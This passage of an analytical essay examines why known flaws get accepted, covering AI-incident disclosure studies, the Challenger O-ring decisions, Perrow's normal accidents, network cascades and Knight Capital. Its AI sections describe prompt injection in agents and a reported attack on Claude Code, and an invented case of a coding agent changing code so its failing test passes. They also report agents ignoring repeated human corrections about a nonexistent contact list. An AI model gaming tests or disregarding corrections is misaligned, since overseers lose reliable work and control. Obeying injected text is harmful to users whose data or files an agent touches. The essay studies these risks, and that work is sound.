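That last number affects how much credit exposure deserves. An agency loses little by giving up a tool that doesn't do its job, so C, the cost of holding back in the earlier launch rule, is close to zero, and even a weak warning can change the decision. A company with a popular and profitable product has more to lose, so these cancellations may overstate how much exposure can influence it. But journalists and critics may have been the ones who showed the agency that its system did not work.

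No one can calculate a rate from the 61, because the total number of systems governments were running is unknown. Most of the countries had no public register of them. Redden and colleagues relied on experts, keyword searches and published documents, and say their list may be incomplete.

### 1,901 incidents and what companies told investors

The largest study starts from failures rather than campaigns or cancellations. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 incidents of harm involving AI, taken from three public databases, with 18,229 documents that 328 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. US law requires companies registered with the commission to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

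AI models sorted the incidents and the companies' risk statements into 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. Allmendinger and colleagues then looked at whether each company had disclosed the relevant type before the incident and whether it did so afterwards. In one incident, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that type of risk before and after the incident. In another, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings at either point.

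| What the company disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The type of risk, both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| The type of risk, only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| The type of risk, only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Nothing about that type of risk | 950 | 50.0% |

When a company had not already disclosed a type of risk, an incident led it to do so 9% of the time. Companies themselves reported 1.7% of all the incidents. In 1% of cases, they revised an existing risk statement to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

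This 1%, the lowest figure in any of the collections, comes from a study of what companies told investors, so it should not be used as the rate at which exposure changes deployments. A company can repair a product without changing its annual report, and a well-drafted general warning may not need editing after an accident. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute several product changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure in filings. For example, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot.

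The sample also misses harms that nobody reported, because the databases depend on news coverage. The study left out companies that did not file with the commission, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet. The sample's great advantage is that it includes incidents whether or not anything happened afterwards. Checking the same 1,901 incidents for patches, restrictions and withdrawals would come much closer to measuring how often exposure changes a deployment.

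### The cases that nobody counts

The other collections suffer from a selection problem, meaning that the outcome of a case affects its chance of being included. A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let r be the true share of exposures that change a deployment, and suppose that a success is k times as likely as a failure to enter a collection. The share of successes in the collection will then be

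k·r / (k·r + 1 − r)

Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems (60%) in the collection by Johnson and colleagues. If successes and failures were equally likely to enter the collection, the true share is also 60%. If successes were 13.5 times as likely to enter, it is only 10%, and if failures were three times as likely, it is about 82%. Nobody has measured this ratio (k), so the 60% figure is compatible with exposure rarely working and with exposure usually working.

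The value of k may be high because a cancelled system often leaves an announcement, a court ruling or a news story for researchers to find, while a warning that someone deleted, or that a manager acknowledged and then forgot, leaves no such record. Beri and Baker saw this in their sample of notable whistleblowers, which contained only successes.

But k could also be too low. When an engineer reports a flaw and a colleague fixes it the same week, nobody outside the company hears about it, and there is no incident for a database to record. Strictly speaking, that warning worked without exposure, but something similar happens when an outside researcher reports a flaw privately and the company fixes it without saying so. Whistleblower collections miss nearly all of these cases, because most insiders go public only after their employer has failed to act.

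The same problem affects comparisons within a collection. Johnson and colleagues found that critics who settled a complaint privately with the owner were less likely to get the system changed or abandoned than those who argued in public. That may well be true, but their public sources would miss private complaints that worked quickly.

More audits would not show how often exposure changes a deployment unless someone also recorded what happened after each one. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened more than 500 articles and found 62 audits of algorithms in public use. Bandy classified each audit by the problem it examined, the organisation, the field and the method. These categories give a good picture of what auditors had looked for, with 21 studies of discrimination and 29 of distortion, such as search results that favour some news outlets. They do not cover whether the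 companies then did anything.

The evidence doesn't support a general rate, either for AI as a whole or for any one kind of exposure. Exposure sometimes works, since Google dropped Dragonfly and three companies repaired their face-analysis software, but these cases don't show whether such results are common. They also don't show whether repairs are more common than withdrawals, as the launch rule would suggest, because the two largest collections of abandoned systems either leave out cases that ended in a repair or count them as failures. To get a rate, researchers would need to list exposures before knowing how they turned out, record the change sought in each case, and check every deployment again after a fixed time. Raji and Buolamwini came close to doing this, but only for three companies and one flaw.

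## Why does a known flaw come to seem acceptable?

Following one flaw through many decisions helps explain how decision-makers come to discount a danger they already have on record, which counting outcomes doesn't explain. The best-documented example is the *Challenger* launch of January 1986. By then NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets, had known for four years that hot gas was damaging seals in the boosters, but they kept approving flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the *normalisation of deviance*. People depart from a safety standard, nothing visibly bad happens, and they gradually accept the departure as normal.

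### What the O-rings did

Each booster was a stack of steel cases, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint between them. When the motor lit, gas pressure was meant to push the first ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. The second ring was a backup, and a layer of putty kept the hottest gas away from the rubber.

In 1977 engineers pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and found that the joint bent open instead of closing. This loosened the rings just when they had to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", but Thiokol doubted that the gap would cause serious trouble. In December 1982 Marshall's managers formally accepted that the second ring might not work once the pressure had risen, so a leak past the first ring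 could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived that requirement the following March. The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that many of them still thought of the second ring as a backup.

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The table follows what happened when it did.

| Flight | What inspectors found afterwards | How NASA and Thiokol dealt with it |
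|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | They did not raise it at the review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged the first rings in two joints | They calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, noted that a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory, and accepted some erosion on later flights |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past first rings, and heat had marked a second ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
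| April 1985 | One first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had eroded the ring behind it | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last |

Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes the cycle behind this history. Officials see a sign of danger, such as a burned O-ring, acknowledge the problem, review the evidence and find the risk acceptable. The shuttle flies and comes back. At the next review, they compare any new damage with what they accepted last time rather than with the original design, which allowed for none. Erosion of 0.05 inches is alarming in a joint that should have no erosion, but it looks modest once the accepted limit is 0.09 inches.

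The engineers were also finding causes and making repairs, which made accepting the flaw seem justified. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check that the rubber rings sealed. They later raised the test pressure in two steps, because putty could hide a bad ring at low pressure. But the higher pressure left holes in the putty, and the holes focused jets of hot gas on the rings. With these increases, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints, at the bottom of the boosters, rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Both organisations knew about this trade-off, and being able to explain the damage made it easy to believe, wrongly, that they had it under control.

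### The night before the launch

In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to his vice president of engineering, warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to work on the joint. The company also had new bench-test results on how cold affects the rubber seals. At 100°F, a seal stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real joint, the second seal was a dependable backup for only about the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

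On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah spoke by telephone with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly, and compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The rings had been at 53°F for the coldest launch so far, in January 1985. Boisjoly had inspected that flight's hardware and found the grease between the rings jet black with soot. Robert Lund, the vice president who had received the July memo, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F.

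Someone on the call said that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he could not quantify the danger when asked. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, thought the data did not change the reasons for accepting the joint. He also objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, because a 53°F limit might keep NASA from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the contractor's recommendation but said he would not launch against it, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission.

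Part of the discussion concerned a plot of damaged rings against temperature. The points formed a rough U, with damage on both cold and warm flights, which suggested that temperature did not matter. But the plot left out every flight without damage because people felt that those flights added nothing, according to Cherry's *Challenger*, a teaching note from the University of Waterloo. With those flights included, damage is clearly more common at low temperatures. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between the cases, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. NASA and Thiokol had the data for this comparison but never made it.

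Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as the previous worst case and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. NASA had officially stopped relying on that backup three years earlier. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody on the line spoke up. The next morning, with the joint at about 31°F, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

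Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that it wasn't. Nobody could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly at a hearing that if he had proved all the joints would fail, the proof would have been wrong, because five of them held.

Past flights also influenced the engineers' own proposal. They chose 53°F because the shuttle had already flown at that temperature, although that was the flight that had worried Boisjoly most. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, could see why NASA questioned 53°F, but not why it would accept anything below 40°F, the bottom of the range for which the motor was supposedly qualified. Mulloy thought that limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, a huge insulated mass that stayed at 55°F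 no matter how cold the seals became.

### Gamble or mistake?

The simplest explanation is that managers knew the launch was dangerous and took a chance to protect the schedule. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model, and it does describe some organisations. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* gives supporting cases, including electrical-equipment executives who admitted knowing that their price-fixing was illegal, and Ford managers who weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto car against deaths in accidents. But a study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

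The commission's evidence gives the gambling account some support. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer", against the views of its engineers. It also found that the officials with final authority over the launch had not heard about the objections. Late that night Mulloy and a colleague telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about the weather facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the argument about the seals. The launch director later testified that NASA would not have launched had he known of the 53°F recommendation.

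Vaughan began with much the same suspicion, because she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct to study. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that her theory failed in the thirteenth month of the project. She had examined three of the most controversial apparent rule violations in depth and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them. She then reconstructed the booster decisions from 1977 onwards, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

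Mulloy may have stayed silent because he thought the question was closed. He testified that the seals were a matter for the booster project to settle at its own level, and that the launch broke no formal launch rule and needed no waiver. This could be an excuse, but it is also consistent with his having followed the procedure. A manager who thought the shuttle might well explode also had little to gain from launching it a few days sooner. Even Boisjoly shared part of the reasoning for flying, telling the commission that the tests of the first 0.17 seconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

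Vaughan's account better explains the years before the launch, when the same reasoning passed review after review. The last night is harder to judge. Managers had an explicit warning and strong motives to doubt it, and such pressure can change what people accept as proof without anyone deciding to gamble. The difference affects the remedy, because a penalty makes going ahead less attractive, which may deter a gambler, but has much less effect on people who have already persuaded themselves that p, the probability of harm in the launch rule given earlier, is tiny.

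Exposing the habit did not end it either. After the *Challenger* accident, Boisjoly complained in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that the two organisations had not rethought risk adequately. In 2003 foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of another shuttle, *Columbia*, during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on re-entry. Vaughan served with the investigators, whose findings were similar to those on *Challenger*. At a NASA lunch afterwards, a woman told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again", according to Hond (2025) in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

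### What 24 safe flights could prove

Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

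Engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines, engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, and NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000. For solid-fuel rockets, an estimate could draw on nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

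The 24 safe flights were very weak evidence for either estimate of the risk. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers'. At 95% confidence, 24 safe flights cannot rule out a risk as high as about 12% per flight.

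The damaged rings were much more informative, but officials found comfort in them. Erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, so they spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from 23 of the earlier flights to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in these joints. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature on the morning of the launch, and found that waiting until it reached 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%. Their model extrapolated to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and they already knew which variable to study, so hindsight may have made the danger look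 easier to calculate than it was. But even a much lower risk would have justified waiting for a warmer day.

### A flaw that AI companies document

Feynman's complaint about safe flights has a close parallel in AI agents, which are systems where a language model carries out a task using tools such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a programmer's files. Agents have a well-known weakness called *prompt injection*, in which the model treats part of an outside text, such as a web page, as an instruction. This happens because the user's commands and untrusted text reach the model through the same channel.

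In their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan explained that vendors could block particular techniques once someone discovered them, but could not rule out the whole class with the models of the time. Nobody knew whether an immune model was possible. Fooling an agent is more serious than fooling a chatbot because an agent can send or delete files as well as produce bad text.

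Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to this flaw in a 2025 essay, arguing that vendors treat the output of language models as reliable although they know it isn't. A summary of the essay, daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, names Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that acknowledge such weaknesses, including data theft and unintended code execution, but release agents anyway under pressure from competitors. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers become less careful or drop human checks. Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", in a passage quoted in Willison (2025), *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had been wondering whether anyone would care about the flaw until it caused a loss big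 enough to make headlines.

A record with no known failures is even weaker evidence of safety for prompt injection than it was for the shuttle. NASA recovered the boosters after almost every flight and could measure the damage, whereas a successful injection may leave nothing that its victim would notice. Attackers, unlike the shuttle's rubber seals, also search for weak points, and they have more reason to as agents gain access to more money and data. A million uses without a known failure would put the risk below about three in a million per use, at 95% confidence, only if somebody would have noticed every failure and future attackers try no harder than past ones.

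The parallel is also looser because NASA had a written standard, so investigators could measure how far the agency had drifted. For agents, the nearest equivalents are general security habits, such as giving a program no more access than it needs, isolating it from important systems and having a person approve risky actions. To show that a vendor had drifted, investigators would want a dated record of which of these checks it required and when it relaxed them. Without one, Rehberger's argument is a plausible diagnosis of the industry, but readers can't use it to tell a company that has grown careless from one that took the same risk from the start.

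Vendors do take precautions against known flaws. In 2026 Anthropic made a setting called auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, and made bold claims about its protection against prompt injection. Willison (2026) reported that Rehberger had found an attack on it with a claimed success rate of 80%. This suggests that confidence in the defence was not yet justified, although one attack by an expert doesn't show how often ordinary users are harmed.

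That September, OpenAI offered a different kind of reassurance about invented instructions that had appeared while a model was working on a task in training. The company acknowledged that the behaviour raised concerns but said, in a passage that Willison quoted, that it had occurred extremely rarely and in a separate training run from the one that produced the final Astra model. Rarity is a fair argument about a random fault, but it would be a poor one about prompt injection, because an attacker can search for the rare case and then repeat it.

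### Telling drift from ordinary risk management

Accepting a known flaw can be reasonable. Every complex machine has known flaws, and an organisation that stopped for each of them would never operate anything. The original standard may also have been too strict. The shuttle's joint was based on the one in the Air Force's Titan rocket. Gas routinely reached Titan's O-rings in ground tests, but more than a thousand of its joints had flown without a failure. If experience suggests that a danger is smaller than people feared, they should lower their estimate. A company that releases an agent with a known weakness, limits what the agent can access and tells its customers about the risk may be making a sensible trade.

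One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether any result could have stopped the next launch. NASA and Thiokol had calculated that erosion would never exceed 0.090 inches. In June 1985 inspectors found that a ring from the April flight had lost 0.171 inches. If managers had agreed beforehand to ground the shuttle when damage passed the predicted maximum, they would have stopped flying seven months before the *Challenger* accident. They blamed the leak test, raised its pressure and kept flying. They did impose a formal constraint, but Mulloy could both impose and waive it, and NASA's top shuttle managers did not know it existed. Five days before *Challenger* launched, staff marked the problem closed in the tracking system, which Mulloy later called an error.

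There can be good reasons to change a limit. Later tests showed that a ring could still seal with 0.125 inches missing. The ring could have failed these tests, so the results were real evidence of how much erosion a ring could withstand, but they could not justify ignoring a ring that had never sealed in flight.

Changing the definition of failure is more suspect. Feynman found an example in the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. American aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure, and the usual rule allowed an engine part to run for only half as long as test samples had survived. After a crack appeared at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, with no margin. It then defended the engines by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition none had failed. NASA had relaxed the rule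 after seeing the cracks, so meeting it was little evidence that the engines were safe, though Feynman accepted that inspecting the blades between flights might make them safe.

An AI company could avoid this by committing to limits before release. For an agent that can read e-mail, it might state what rate of successful injections it would accept and what access it would remove if the rate were higher. Outside testers who are free to adapt to its defences would measure the rate. Any exception would need approval from someone outside the product team and would expire on a fixed date. A result like Rehberger's would then either lead to a restriction or force the company to change its rule publicly. Outsiders could check whether the new rule permits anything the old one forbade, and what evidence, other than the lack of a disaster so far, justified the change. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework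 sets roughly this kind of limit for other dangers.

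## Why are warnings about connected systems so hard to act on?

The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch could point to a particular rubber ring and explain how it would fail. People who worry about connected systems often can't do this, because they expect harm from several small failures that happen to combine, and they don't know which ones. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in some systems.

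### Accidents without a broken part to blame

Perrow's theory came out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when over half of a reactor core melted. In an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the combination made the instrument readings misleading, even though they were correct. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived two hours later had not seen the problem afresh.

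Perrow thought that two properties made a system prone to accidents that grow out of small failures. The first is *complex interaction*, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. For example, a chemical plant becomes more complex when it uses waste heat from one process to warm another. The second is *tight coupling*, in which one event follows another too quickly or directly for people to step in. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them.

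Adding alarms and backups may not help, because each is one more part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should be in charge, since an organisation can hardly centralise control and leave it to the operators at the same time. Tight coupling favours central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complex interactions favour the operators, who are close enough to notice when something odd is happening.

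Disasters of this kind are far less common than failures of single components, and Perrow counted *Challenger*, Bhopal and Chernobyl as avoidable mistakes instead. But he proposed abandoning, shrinking or redesigning the most dangerous complex systems. Somebody who gives a warning of this kind is therefore asking for something very expensive with little specific evidence. In the launch rule given earlier, the cost of holding back (C) is large, and the warner has trouble defending any figure for the probability of harm (p).

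A rival group, the high-reliability researchers, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to training, learning from experience, and making safety a goal at every level. People in these organisations treat small failures as symptoms of larger problems, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most make the decision, regardless of rank. If this view is right, decision-makers can respond to a warning about a complex system by running it better instead of abandoning it.

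Perrow, who was not neutral, reported that the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Accident records alone will not settle the dispute, because both sides expect serious accidents to be rare, so a clean record is weak evidence, as it was with the shuttle's 24 safe flights. Perrow conceded that most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had become simpler or more loosely coupled over time.

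### Two networks that depend on each other

Perrow's argument is qualitative, but physicists have worked out exactly how one kind of connected system collapses. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied systems such as a power grid and the computers that control it. The power stations need the computers, which in turn need electricity.

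Start with a single network whose nodes have k links each on average, placed at random. Damage destroys some nodes and leaves a fraction p. A surviving node works only if it still connects to the main body of the network. Let P be the fraction of the original nodes that do. The chance that a node has no link to the main body is e^(−kP), so

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

Now take two such networks and pair each node in one with a node in the other, so that neither can work without its partner. A pair of nodes has to connect to the main body in both networks, so the same condition applies twice:

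P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The table gives the solutions for an average of four links per node.

| Nodes that survive the damage (p) | Working part of one network | Working part of the interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network's working part shrinks as p falls, and the network fails only when p reaches 25%. The pair fails at about 61%, with nearly a third of it still working. A tester who tried 65% and then 62% would see the losses speeding up but would still find more than a third of the system running. Someone who wanted to keep operating could fairly say that it had passed. In a network of limited size, chance also affects the outcome close to the threshold, so the same test could end in survival one time and collapse another.

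Even during the collapse, the damage can appear to be levelling off. Suppose 60% of the nodes survive the initial damage. The first network loses the nodes that are now cut off, then the second loses their partners and any nodes that those partners connected to the rest, and the losses continue back and forth between the two networks. The working part falls to 53%, then 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%. For the next several steps it loses only a point or two each time. Then the losses grow again, and by about the fifteenth step nothing is left.

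Testing the networks separately could lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion. A few highly connected nodes make a single network harder to break up by random damage, but they make an interdependent pair easier to break up, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

Experiments with coupled superconductors have confirmed the abrupt collapse, according to the review *Multilayer network science* (2025). But the collapse depends on strong assumptions, such as every node having a partner it cannot function without. *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks* (2026) cites work showing that looser dependence makes the collapse gradual, and that linking networks does not always make it more abrupt.

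The model is only an analogy for AI systems. Nobody knows the values of k or p for a company's AI agents, some of those agents have substitutes, and engineers can make repairs during a failure. The model also describes parts that stop working, whereas an agent with a wrong answer usually keeps running. It shows that a system can pass a test and be close to collapse, but it can't be used to establish that a particular AI system is in that position.

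### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update cost Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) findings on the failure, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

The fault was in a router, a program that took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until each customer's order was filled. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was full and did not test whether Power Peg still worked, but this had no effect while the function was unused.

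In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Starting at about 8:01 on 1 August, before trading opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. By Meyer and Otto's distinction, the e-mails were signs of danger but not yet warnings, because nobody had told anyone what could go wrong. To give a warning, someone would have needed to know three facts, which dated from 2003, 2005 and the previous week: the old code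 was still on one server, its counter no longer worked, and the new orders would switch it on.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and could not detect when to stop. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limit, and the limit was not connected to the router, so the orders continued while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

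Much of this fits Perrow's theory. Several harmless faults combined, events moved faster than people could understand them, and a sensible-looking response made things worse. But the SEC also found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident, and high-reliability researchers recommend this kind of ordinary discipline.

Knight had also had a smaller accident earlier. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. When its compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They never considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.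 Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

### How errors spread among AI agents

Companies now connect AI agents so that one agent's output becomes part of another's instructions. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a single error could spread through teams of agents built with six popular software frameworks. They planted the error, a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

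This is good evidence that an accepted error can spread through a whole team, but weaker evidence about how often agents would accept an error, because an agent has more reason to trust its standing instructions than a colleague's message.

In two frameworks where a supervisor directs several workers, the false statement spread to the whole team when Xie and colleagues planted it with the supervisor. When they planted it with a worker, it reached only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Teams of agents that worked separately, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. A coordinator can therefore catch the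 workers' mistakes but also spread its own, which is close to Perrow's dilemma about central control.

Connecting agents is often worth the risk. The best team of agents that Kim and colleagues tested did 81% better than a single agent on a financial task, although another team did 70% worse on a planning task. It is true that connected agents spread errors, but a company can't work out from that alone which of its systems to change.

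Agents can also keep an error going after people have corrected it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real and spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies did not prevent this.

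### Every part passes its test

In that case the harm was wasted time, and people could see the problem. A company that tests its agents one at a time might see nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues stress that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, since some failures appear only after many rounds of interaction. They recommend assembling the whole system in a controlled setting and deliberately introducing faults. This takes much more work than testing each agent, and a decision-maker whose agents have all passed their individual tests may not see why it is necessary.

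Software development has the same problem. Russo (2026) gives an invented example in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*. One coding agent rewrites a billing function and wrongly leaves out the last day of each month. A second agent working on the same file finds that its own test now fails, so it leaves out the last day as well to make the test pass. Reviewers approve both changes. If someone later finds and reverses the first mistake, the second remains.

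To find where faults could spread like this, Russo examined 33,105 changes by coding agents in 2,731 public code repositories. Russo counted two changes as linked if they were open at the same time and altered the same file. A fault keeps spreading, as in an epidemic, if each faulty change passes it to more than one other change on average. In 13 of the repositories, this would happen even if a fault crossed fewer than one in 20 links. Those 13 held 42.5% of all the changes.

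Reviewers who look at one change at a time cannot see this risk, but a company could calculate it from records it already keeps. The calculation shows only where faults can spread. Russo did not measure how often they do spread from one change to another, so a manager could accept every number in the study and still believe the real rate is far below one in 20.

### Nobody owns the combination

A warning also needs someone with the authority to act on it. At Knight, one company owned every part of the system, but nobody was looking at how the parts might combine. When agents from different organisations deal with each other, there may be nobody with authority over the combined system. Reid and colleagues point out that no single organisation's controls can address some of these failures. Sometimes investigators may not even find a decisive mistake, because the harm came from many actions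 that were each reasonable.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee modelled groups of agents built on the same underlying AI model. They argue that the main danger then lies in the group as a whole, and that separating the agents or making them more varied can limit contagion without removing the weakness they share. This is a mathematical argument, not a record of actual failures, but it suggests why a bank might reasonably ignore a warning about its own agent. The bank cannot change what its competitors use, and if it alone gives up the shared model, most of the danger remains.

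*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that dividing responsibility can provide useful checks if people's roles and powers to intervene are clear, but becomes dangerous when important activity falls into the gaps between roles. It also cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions involved. Without one, the warning that complex systems fail could be raised against nearly anything, so decision-makers will discount it.

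### When nobody can name the path

Before 2000, governments and companies did act on a warning about connected systems. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so computers might misread 2000 as 1900. People knew from the warning what the flaw was and when it would matter, and they could search for it one program at a time. Many small failures still occurred, but they stayed isolated. Perrow credited the repairs, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

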